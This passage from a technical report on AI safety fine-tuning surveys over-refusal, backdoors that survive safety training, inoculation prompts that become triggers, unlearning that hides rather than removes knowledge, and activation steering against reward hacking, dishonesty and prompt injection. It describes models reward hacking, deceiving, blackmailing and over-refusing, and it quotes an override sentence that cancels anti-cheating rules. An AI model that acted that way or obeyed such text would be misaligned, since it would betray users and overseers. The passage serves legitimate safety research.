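A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured this over-refusal in Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, selected the prompts that most often succeeded, and trained the model on its own safe answers to them. In a second version, they added an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, each paired with a helpful answer.

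| Training | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless lookalikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Jailbreaks and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

If a service received 10,000 requests, 100 of them jailbreaks and the rest plain and harmless, training on jailbreaks alone would prevent about 9 harmful answers and cause about 2,700 extra refusals. The mixed version would prevent about 6 harmful answers and cause about 970 extra refusals. Whether either is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful answer does, but a developer who looked only at the first column would miss this tradeoff.

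An automated search can favour over-refusal. When Chen and colleagues' agents optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark, the methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

### Lost ability

Training settings that work for one model can badly damage another. Zhang and colleagues applied the settings they had tuned for Qwen to Llama-3.1-8B, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this by making 85% of the training data ordinary material, but the rate of sycophancy then fell by only just over two percentage points.

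Smaller losses of ability are easy to miss. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions. Scores for following instructions still fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check used only 200 test prompts, so it could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A model that passes has not collapsed, but it may still have lost some ability.

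### Safety worn away by later training

Later training can also undo a fix, even when the new data is harmless. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary examples with no harmful content. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. In a version with extra safety training, it rose from 0% to 85.7%. With LoRA, the original model complied with only 2.4% after 100 examples, but with 44.8% after 5,000. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on school maths problems substantially weakened two models' safety.

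Other experiments found less damage. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four small models with LoRA on several harmless datasets. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data, then rarer again, and the two largest models ended about where they had started. Part of the apparent harm came from the judge that scored the answers. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. The measured effect depends on the model, the settings and the judge, so developers need to measure it for their own case.

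The damage at least takes little data to repair. Ten safety examples brought Guo and colleagues' models back to 0% after the training on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after the training on 5,000. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" reduced the 85.7% to 34.9%, which suggests that the models could still recognise harmful requests but no longer acted on this. Given Gupta and colleagues' results, anyone who repairs a model with a handful of refusals should check that it still answers harmless questions.

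### What a fix costs

The data can be cheap, since a language model can generate a few thousand examples in hours. For the clinic, the main expense would be paying a pharmacist to check the answers. Computing costs depend on the model's size and the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour each, so running five for 48 hours costs about $960. At half an hour per attempt, 150 attempts also take about 75 GPU-hours of training, and a large production model would need far more.

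**Re-testing** may well cost more than the training. Fine-tuning changes the weights used for every prompt, so earlier safety results describe a model that is no longer in use. Ruling out a harmful-answer rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent answers, as the previous section showed. Testing for 20 kinds of harm would therefore take about 60,000 answers, plus judging, human checks and tests of ordinary abilities.

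All of this takes time, and during the **delay** the developer must either withdraw the faulty model or leave it running. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the safety examples to the model's general training data instead of patching the finished model, because this damages its abilities less. But users then have to wait for the next version.

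## When fine-tuning hides a behaviour instead of removing it

Even if the clinic's retrained chatbot passes every test its developer wrote, it can still give the dangerous advice again when a prompt contains certain cues. A cue can be as ordinary as a request to format the answer as code. When a cue brings back broad harmful behaviour, researchers call the problem conditional misalignment.

### Backdoors planted on purpose

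Researchers first studied this problem by deliberately hiding behaviours in models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to have backdoors, behaviours that stay dormant until a trigger appears in the prompt. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), so they looked safer in tests but still had their backdoors.

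Later work has made more progress on finding backdoors than on removing them. Anthropic reported that simple probes can detect sleeper agents. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use the same kind of probe to switch backdoors off. They steered 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who downloads a suspect model doesn't know the trigger.

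### Bad data diluted with good

Ordinary training can accidentally produce something like a backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues showed that three common remedies for emergent misalignment can do this. They used the standard test of eight questions on subjects such as boredom, marriage and making quick money.

One remedy is to dilute the bad data with good data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures, in different proportions, of ordinary helpful chat answers and the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment experiments. They then asked the models the eight questions twice, once plainly and once with a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the user's message) telling the model to fill in a template and return its answer as a Python string.

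| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned, plain questions | Misaligned, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A small amount of chat data was enough for models to nearly pass the plain test, even when 90% of their training data was insecure code. Adding chat data had far less effect on the misalignment rate under the coding prompt. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered that rate by less than three percentage points for GPT-4o. Some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code.

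The cue can also be much narrower than "anything about code". In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the researchers gave the same questions a maritime setting, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, had not dropped. A developer who did not know about the fish recipes would have had no reason to test the model with questions about fishing trips.

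### Repair training after the damage

A developer who discovers emergent misalignment late can train the model again on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but the rate was 0.41% with the coding prompt, about ten times as high.

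The ratio makes the result sound worse than it is, because it rests on few misaligned answers. The researchers repeated the experiment with three models, so each rate comes from at most 2,400 answers, and 0.41% of that is about ten. Most of the problem also came from two of the eight questions. This is fair evidence that some misalignment remained, but the repair worked far better than dilution did. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, showed the same pattern. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment under the coding prompt remained after about 43,000 chat examples.

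### Inoculation prompts that become triggers

Inoculation prompting means asking for the bad behaviour during training. To test it, Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The copies behaved well without a system prompt, but they gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI," and especially often under one that told the model not to worry about offending people. None of these harmless instructions had this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

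In another experiment, researchers mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked to answer in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." In nine of them, the persona almost disappeared when there was no system prompt. When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the persona appeared in nearly 100% of answers.

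Other prompts also brought the persona back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler, while others did up to 90% of the time. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", triggered the persona at a substantial rate. The models had apparently learned to react more to the instruction's general form, or to a few of its words, than to its meaning.

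The choice of inoculation prompt affects how easily the persona returns. A second prompt, which asked for the kind of answer that "a well-known 20th-century person might have given", suppressed the persona completely in every run. Only prompts with nearly the same meaning brought it back, and the same prompt without "well-known" did not.

However, in a small experiment by Bejjani (2026), which Dubiński and colleagues cite, the inoculation prompts that best prevented misalignment were also the strongest triggers afterwards. The selection rule in the previous section, which favours the instruction that produces the bad behaviour most often, may therefore also select the most effective trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a stratified version of inoculation prompting to narrow the range of triggers, and explores locking the behaviour behind a password.

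### Residual behaviour or displacement?

The persona's rise from 31% to nearly 100% suggests displacement but doesn't establish it. The 31% figure comes from models with neither inoculation nor a system prompt, and the near-100% figure comes from models with both, so either difference could explain the gap.

We can tell whether the remedy removed the harmful behaviour or only hid it by giving the same prompt to the treated model and to an unfixed model, which was trained on the same bad data without the remedy. For each model, *r*(*P*) is the rate of harmful answers under prompt *P*.

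$$r_{\text{fixed}}(P) > r_{\text{unfixed}}(P) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{displacement}$$

If the fixed model shows the behaviour less often than before, but still more often than a model that never saw the bad data, some of the behaviour remains. Dubiński and colleagues report the numbers for several of their experiments, including the persona experiment, in an appendix.

| Training data and model | Prompt used in the test | Unfixed | Fixed | Verdict |
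|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Classroom wording | 64.1% | 8.0% | Residual |
| Wrong trivia answers (DeepSeek-V3.1) | Inoculation prompt | 17.9–24.9% | 0.2–8.7% | Residual |
| Hitler persona (GPT-4.1) | Inoculation prompt | 0% | nearly 100% | Displacement |
| Hitler persona (GPT-4.1) | "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | 0–90%, by run | Unclear |

The persona is a clear case of displacement. Before inoculation, the prompt about unexpected characters suppressed the persona entirely, and afterwards it produced the persona almost every time. The prompt about being funny, however, already produced the persona in 69% of answers from models without inoculation. Someone who looked only at the inoculated models would have blamed inoculation for the persona's appearance under both prompts.

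Dilution and repair training both lowered the average rate of the behaviour under the coding prompt but did not eliminate it. On some of the eight questions, however, the rate was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell when the share rose further. Diluting the data may therefore have increased the behaviour on those questions, even though the average fell.

The models inoculated with "malicious, evil" are harder to classify. The researchers tested the harmless prompts on the original model and on one trained on secure code, but not on one trained on insecure code without inoculation. In their other experiments, GPT-4.1 models trained that way gave misaligned answers 36–58% of the time, even to plain questions. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers at most 31% of the time, so their misalignment is probably residual, although the training settings differed.

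Work on inoculation often leaves out this comparison. Riché and colleagues search for triggers with nine categories of prompt, including negations of the inoculation prompt and harmless sentences that share a keyword with it. They measure the strength of a trigger as

$$S(P) = [u_T(P) - u_T(N)] - [u_B(P) - u_B(N)]$$

where *u* is the rate of the unwanted trait, *T* the trained model, *B* the model before any fine-tuning and *N* a neutral prompt. The second bracket removes the effect the prompt would have had anyway. This is a good way to find triggers. But *B* never saw the bad data, so a high *S* does not show whether inoculation created the trigger or failed to remove it.

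### Training on the model's own answers and reasoning

Dubiński and colleagues found that two changes to the training data made inoculation prompting safer. One was to use answers that the model had written itself. When the inoculation prompt asks for wrong trivia answers, the model already tends to give them, so its own answers contain little that is new to it and training on them changes it less. Another model's answers differ in style and detail, so they give it more to learn.

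To test this, the researchers collected wrong answers from five models, grouped them by how improbable they were for the model about to be trained, and trained on each group separately. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose from 0.2% with the least improbable answers to 8.7% with the second most improbable group, then fell to 7.4% with the most improbable. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 2.7% to 15.8%.

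Training a model on its own answers didn't reliably help, though. GPT-4.1's rate under the inoculation prompt was 11.6% after training on its own wrong trivia answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. In a similar experiment, DeepSeek's rate was 2.1% with its own answers and 18.4% with Qwen's. Qwen hardly benefited, at 15.1% and 16.1%. The best result came from insecure code that the user requested for teaching. GPT-4.1's rate under the classroom wording fell from 8.0% to 0% there, and a second way of generating the code gave nearly the same result.

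The other change was to include written reasoning in the training examples. Reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer, so I should give one" provides a harmless explanation for the answer that follows. DeepSeek's rate under the inoculation prompt was 3.1% after training on Qwen's answers with their reasoning, about half the 6.3% after training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted. The researchers also compare these figures with the 18.4% from the earlier experiment, but most of that drop occurred without any reasoning in the data and may come from the format of the examples or from differences in how the researchers selected the answers.

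For the clinic, this makes the old chat logs from the previous section a risky choice for inoculation. Staff wrote them, not the chatbot, and they contain no reasoning. The developer could first ask the chatbot to rewrite the logs in its own words, but would then have to check that the rewrites kept the friendly style.

### Safety training on chat, misbehaviour in agent tasks

Anthropic found a similar gap in a more realistic setting. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The models learned to reward hack and became broadly misaligned. The researchers then gave them standard safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts.

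Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some agent tests. The 70% compares the same tests before and after safety training, so this is residual behaviour. Anthropic later attributed blackmail by some Claude 4 models to safety training made up mostly of chat without tools, which fits this result. A developer who uses chat examples to correct an agent's behaviour should expect the correction to work best in chat.

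MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which gave the production result described in the previous section. They measured the improvement without the training prompt, so it doesn't show how the models behave when a similar prompt appears in use. When they instead rewrote finished runs to add permission to hack and fine-tuned a model on them, the model still became misaligned, especially on agent tests. This is consistent with the trivia experiments, where inoculation worked better on answers the model had just produced under the same prompt.

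### Unlearning that leaves the knowledge in place

Some fine-tuning is meant to delete knowledge, such as how to attack a computer network. Developers call this unlearning, and they usually check it by asking the model questions on the subject. A low score could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that it remains but the model no longer expresses it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, examined public models that had been trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They studied individual neurons, the small units inside an MLP. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activity, so researchers can compare its contribution before and after unlearning.

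The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* that, after unlearning, some of the 23 models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the usual test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

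Unlearning hid the knowledge in two main ways. In some models, cybersecurity text triggered a disruption in the model's calculations, so it answered questions on the subject poorly. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. In other models, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers, and the last layers then suppressed it. Much of the suppression came from neurons that were active on all kinds of text. Unlearning had made these neurons 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active with one method.

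Small changes partly reversed the unlearning. In several models, the researchers restored some of the right answers to first place by resetting a few dozen of a model's roughly 460,000 neurons. Two methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the activations in one common direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer came first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Models below 50% would not have counted among the 14, so that figure may understate how many still had the knowledge.

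Resetting neurons requires access to the weights, but other methods can recover knowledge without first locating it. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on others that could not be worked out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网. The training could not have taught the models those other facts, so the weights must still have contained them.

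Sometimes changing the question is enough to recover hidden knowledge. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which models seemed to have forgotten information on standard tests, but not when the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. The recovery rate reached 84.3% in the most successful case, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). Hiding knowledge may still be acceptable in a model that the developer hosts and monitors, since the knowledge takes some effort to extract. It is a poor safeguard if the weights are released, because anyone can then fine-tune the model to recover the knowledge.

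### A learned condition or incomplete erasure

There are two explanations for why a cue can still trigger a behaviour after a fix. Training may have taught the model a condition, such as "misbehave when the prompt contains code", or the model may have learned to misbehave in general and the fix did not work in every context. Dubiński and colleagues combine the two explanations, suggesting that bad data changes both a model's general tendencies and its reactions to particular features of a prompt, and that the usual fixes mostly correct the general tendencies.

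The persona experiment is the best evidence for a learned condition. The unfixed models never showed the persona under the inoculation prompt, so training must have created the link between the two rather than failed to remove it. The fish recipes also favour this explanation, because a model that poisons only fish dishes fits the training data perfectly.

Repair training looks more like incomplete removal than hiding. GPT-4o first learned from insecure code alone, and later training on chat data removed nearly all of the misalignment. Mixing the 6,000 insecure examples with the 10,000 good ones from the start would have made about 38% of the data insecure. Training on mixtures with only 20% insecure code left misalignment of 22.3% under the coding prompt, compared with 0.41% after the two-stage training. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model more readily learns to misbehave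 only under certain conditions when it sees good and bad examples together.

The explanations lead to different remedies. If the fix missed some contexts, the developer can add good examples from those contexts, such as agent tasks or answers in the nurses' form. If the model learned a condition for when to show the behaviour, those examples may only make the condition more precise, as adversarial training sometimes did with sleeper agents. To check, the developer can train on some of the known cues and test on the rest. If the model improves only on the trained cues, that suggests it has learned a narrower condition.

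Neither explanation fits unlearning neatly. The models had the knowledge before unlearning, so erasure was certainly incomplete in many of them. But in the group where cybersecurity text disrupts the calculations, the unlearning itself depends on a condition, which shows that a condition can hide a capability as well as reveal a misbehaviour.

### Small and artificial experiments

Dubiński and colleagues rightly call their set-up a toy setting. They fine-tuned finished models on small datasets that contained far more bad material than a careful developer would allow. They also knew what was in the data, so they could choose cues that were likely to work. Their rates depend heavily on a few questions. In the experiment with code for teaching, three of the eight questions account for about 7.7 of the 8.0 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to how the models would answer other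 questions.

It is also uncertain whether production training causes such broad misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned reward hacking through reinforcement learning alone. The model learned some hacks that depended on context and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues did find broad misalignment, but they had also trained their models on synthetic documents. If broad misalignment is rare in practice, fixes will hide it less often, although tests could still miss a reward hack that appears only in some contexts.

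The objection applies less to the general pattern than to the particular rates. MacDiarmid and colleagues used production coding tasks and standard safety training and still found misbehaviour that chat tests missed. The unlearning experiments used public models that other researchers had trained to forget information, without intending to hide anything. And users don't need to guess a secret trigger if the cue is part of their normal work, as code is for a programming assistant.

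The small experiments may be a worse guide to inoculation prompting than to the other remedies. Anthropic's production training uses the model's own outputs and includes reasoning, both of which reduced conditional misalignment in those experiments. Reward hacking is also milder than imitating Hitler, and Dubiński and colleagues suspect that inoculation works better when the model doesn't already associate the behaviour with malice. But their experiments did not include reinforcement learning, so they could not check whether an inoculated production model would misbehave again when a user's prompt happened to resemble the inoculation prompt.

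## Building and applying a steering vector

Retraining can hide a behaviour without removing it, so a developer may prefer to leave the weights unchanged and counter the behaviour by altering the model's activations as it runs. This requires a direction in activation space that corresponds to the behaviour, a layer at which to intervene, and a rule for how strongly to intervene on each token.

### From examples to a direction

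The clinic's developer could take 50 questions about missed doses and collect two chatbot answers to each, one that recommends a double dose and one that doesn't. The developer runs the model on all 100 answers, records the activations at one layer, and averages them separately for the bad and the good answers. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{bad}} - \bar h_{\text{good}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{bad}} - \bar h_{\text{good}} \rVert}$$

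The projection *v*·*h* is a single number that measures how far a token's activations *h* lie in the direction of the bad advice.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers share, such as medical vocabulary, but keeps every difference between them. If the good answers all happen to be shorter, *v* is partly a direction for length. Meek and colleagues ran into this problem with a coding agent. They contrasted sentences in which the model moved towards cheating with sentences in which it declined to cheat. Declining usually meant submitting a program that failed its tests, so their vector pushed the model away from cheating but also towards finishing the task.

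A steering direction can also come from a classifier or a neuron. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell honest answers from dishonest ones and used its weights as the steering vector, which pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference in averages. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so a developer without labelled examples can look for a suitable neuron and steer with its vector. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons partly by the text that activates them most, and found that the neurons' vectors steered models about as well as trained methods.

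To choose the layer, Meek and colleagues built a direction at every fourth layer and kept layer 35, where it best separated cheating from declining to cheat in transcripts they had set aside. But steering at a layer where a behaviour is easy to detect does not always change that behaviour, so Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, at one layer at a time and scored the answers. Honesty improved most around layer 26, and compassion towards distressed users around layer 29.

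### Addition, capping and floors

The simplest operation is addition, which moves every token by the same amount *s*:

$$h \leftarrow h + s\,v$$

If *v* points towards the unwanted behaviour, *s* is negative. Addition also shifts tokens that show no trace of the behaviour. Capping changes a token only if its projection exceeds a threshold *τ*, and then brings the projection down to exactly *τ*:

$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; v \cdot h - \tau)\,v$$

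A floor does the reverse. It raises any projection below *τ* up to *τ*, which is useful when *v* points towards something the developer wants more of:

$$h \leftarrow h + \max(0,\; \tau - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose a model represented each token with only two numbers, the vector *v* = (0.6, 0.8) pointed towards bad advice, and the cap *τ* was 2.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations *h* | (1, 1) | (5, 2.5) |
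| Projection *v*·*h* | 1.4 | 5 |
| After capping at 2 | (1, 1) | (3.2, 0.1) |
| After addition with *s* = −3 | (−0.8, −1.4) | (3.2, 0.1) |

Token A is below the cap, so capping doesn't change it. Token B exceeds the cap by 3, so capping subtracts 3*v* and lowers its projection to 2. Addition with *s* = −3 has the same effect on token B, but it also lowers token A's projection from 1.4 to −1.6, even though token A needed no correction.

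Capping suits behaviours that show up in short bursts. In the coding transcripts, the highest projection over the last stretch of reasoning predicted cheating better than the average projection did, so Meek and colleagues had reason to cap only the peaks.

### Keeping a model in character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced capping in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models answer questions while playing 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The axis is the average for the model's normal assistant persona minus the average for the roles. It therefore points towards the wanted behaviour, and capping sets a minimum along it, which is a floor in this report's terms.

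The researchers tested the method on 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona. They set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, which is roughly the assistant's average. To get a useful effect, they had to steer several neighbouring layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

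Without steering, 65% to 89% of the jailbreaks worked, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly 26–35% working. Lu and colleagues also used the same tests to choose the layers and threshold and to report their results, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new tests.

The method also helped in conversations where nobody was attempting a jailbreak. Models tended to drift away from the assistant persona when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one simulated conversation, Llama eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the messages with steering, the model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. Individual cases like this illustrate the effect but do not measure how often it occurs.

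### Steering a coding agent away from cheating

Meek and colleagues compared several vectors and operations on Qwen3.5-27B, an open Alibaba model. They gave it programming tasks with corrupted tests, which a correct program cannot pass. Of 103 transcripts, 42 ended in a successful hack. From these tasks the researchers built three kinds of vector:

- The **difference-in-means** vector contrasts sentences that move towards a hack with sentences that decline one, as described above.
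- The **optimised** vector comes from training. The researchers froze the model and adjusted only the vector, so that 108 sentences committing to a hack became less probable and short statements such as "I should not cheat here" became more probable.
- The **specification** vector comes from runs in which the prompt contained written rules against cheating. It contrasts the reasoning that cites those rules with the rest of the reasoning.

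As a baseline, the researchers gave the model the rules without any steering. The rules forbid hard-coded answers and changes to the tests, and require the model to report impossible tasks honestly. In every steering setting, the researchers steered at layer 35, on the tokens of the model's reasoning. They also gave the model the original tasks with correct tests, to see whether it could still program. The table shows some of the settings, each with 60 runs on corrupted tasks and 60 on original ones.

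| Setting | Hacked | Honest submission | Original tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Difference in means, cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Difference in means, cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Difference in means, addition of −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Optimised, cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 65% |
| Optimised, addition of 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
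| Specification, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
| Specification, addition of 8 | 3% | 80% | 72% |

(The remaining runs on corrupted tasks ended without an honest submission or a hack. The signs differ because some vectors point towards cheating and others away from it.)

Stronger caps reduced hacking more. Lowering the threshold for the difference-in-means vector from 0 to −4, −8 and −12 cut the hack rate from 10% to 5%, 3% and 0%. This pattern is good evidence that the direction matters. The effect on programming ability is less certain. The 90% intervals extend about ten points either way, so neither the rise to 82% nor the fall to 65% is clearly real.

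These results don't show that capping does less damage than addition, though in theory it should because it changes fewer tokens. With the difference-in-means vector, the model solved 72–77% of the original tasks under capping and 70–77% under addition. With the optimised vector, addition did better, at 72–82% against 63–70% for capping.

The written rules worked about as well as steering and need no access to activations, but another instruction can override them. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers added one sentence to the user's message saying that the only goal was to pass the tests and that any rule against this did not apply. They did not try the same sentence on a steered model, so the experiment does not show whether steering is more robust.

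Next, the researchers tested whether vectors from coding would reduce reward hacking in ordinary language tasks. They used 91 of 400 examples to readjust the steering strengths and tested on the other 309. The unsteered model hacked in 42% of them. Adding the difference-in-means vector lowered this to 28%, and adding the original optimised vector lowered it to 23%. The lowest rate, 6%, came from a new optimised vector with target sentences rewritten for these tasks, so it isn't pure transfer from coding. At that setting, 11% of the answers were degenerate, compared with 4% before steering.

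The difference-in-means vector needed a strength of −24 on these tasks, whereas −6 had been enough to stop the hacks in coding. A developer who applies a vector to a new kind of task should therefore expect to retune its strength.

The same vector also changed how often characters lied in fiction. Meek and colleagues had the model write short stories in which someone faces an awkward question, such as whether a broken stereo was already faulty before it went in the post. Without steering, the character lied in about 33% of the stories. Steering strongly towards cheating raised this to 56%, while steering equally strongly away from cheating lowered it only to 27%. The direction seems to be related to dishonesty in general, although steering away from cheating made lying more common in one of the six stories.

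### Steering towards honesty

Herbster and colleagues tried to steer honesty directly. In each of their 50 training scenarios, the model is given a role and told it has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two versions of the prompt, which differ only in a final instruction to tell the truth or to deflect. This keeps most other differences out of the vector.

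They compared addition with two rules that act only on tokens whose projection falls below a boundary *m*, which the classifier learned from the training examples. The target rule moves such a token to a value typical of honest answers. The mirror rule reflects it across the boundary:

$$h \leftarrow h + 2\alpha\,(m - v \cdot h)\,v$$

With *α* = 1 this is an exact reflection, and a larger *α* moves tokens further. The further a token is below the boundary, the more it moves, and one just below the boundary barely moves.

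The researchers then used the same vector on tests that differed from the training scenarios. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Test | No steering | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score on MASK, which pressures models to lie | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Games of *Among Us* won by the crew when only the impostors are steered | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| MASK score after fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

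In *Among Us*, impostors have to deceive the other players to win, so the crew's gains suggest that the vector works even when the incentive to lie comes from the game rather than an instruction. In the last row, the vector came from the original model but still worked after fine-tuning had changed the weights, so a developer may not always need a new vector for each version. But dishonesty was only part of that model's problem, and steering reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

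These results are better than those of some earlier studies. Herbster and colleagues cite two evaluations from 2025 in which prompting or fine-tuning beat steering, and attribute much of the difference to their better training examples and more careful choice of layer. On MASK, their steering cut dishonesty by about 60%, compared with 15% in one of the earlier studies.

The mirror rule preserved the model's general abilities best, while addition damaged them on all three benchmarks. The target rule also damaged Llama's abilities, because ordinary text on unrelated subjects often fell near or below the honesty boundary. The rule treated this text as dishonest and moved it a long way unnecessarily.

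A set of neutral examples can help with this. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier to separate examples of the unwanted behaviour from neutral text that steering should leave unchanged. The classifier gives each token a score *g* between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the steering it receives:

$$h \leftarrow (1-g)\,h + g\,T(h)$$

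Here *T*(*h*) is the result of any steering method at full strength. For the clinic, the neutral set would include questions about billing and opening hours as well as good medical answers.

### Steering only part of the text

A developer can also restrict steering to certain parts of the text. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses this to counter prompt injection. The vector comes from pairs of runs that differ only in whether the agent follows an instruction hidden in a web page or file. The system subtracts the vector from the activations at every token that a tool returns, but not from those at the user's tokens. Because the system always does this, an attacker has no detector or threshold to evade.

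The defence reduced the success rate of attacks on new examples from 21–100% to 0–17% across five open models with 8 to 106 billion parameters. The models kept 93–100% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks, but lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text. Attackers who adapted their methods to the benchmark succeeded in 67–73% of attempts without the defence, and about a quarter as often with it on the two models that Russinovich tested most thoroughly.

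The defence was weaker when the attacker only supplied a false detail, such as the wrong account number for a payment the user had requested, rather than trying to take over the task. It resisted 13 of 18 such attacks. The agent's choice of detail could be read from its activations only as it wrote the detail down, and none of the steering Russinovich tried removed the problem. Russinovich suggests controls that track where each detail came from.

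### Backdoors that steering did not switch off

Harabor and colleagues failed to switch off backdoors by steering along the direction of a kind of probe that can detect them (see the previous section). No single steering intervention worked across a whole family of models without breaking them.

A direction that reveals a behaviour may be useless for changing it. Russinovich therefore keeps a direction only if it passes tests, set in advance, that check whether it changes the behaviour and leaves the model's abilities intact. Testing random directions of the same size is also useful, because a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a behaviour by disrupting the model. None of the 20 steering settings that Meek and colleagues report used a random direction. However, general disruption is unlikely to explain their results, because stronger caps had a steady effect and programming scores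 stayed stable.

### What steering needs

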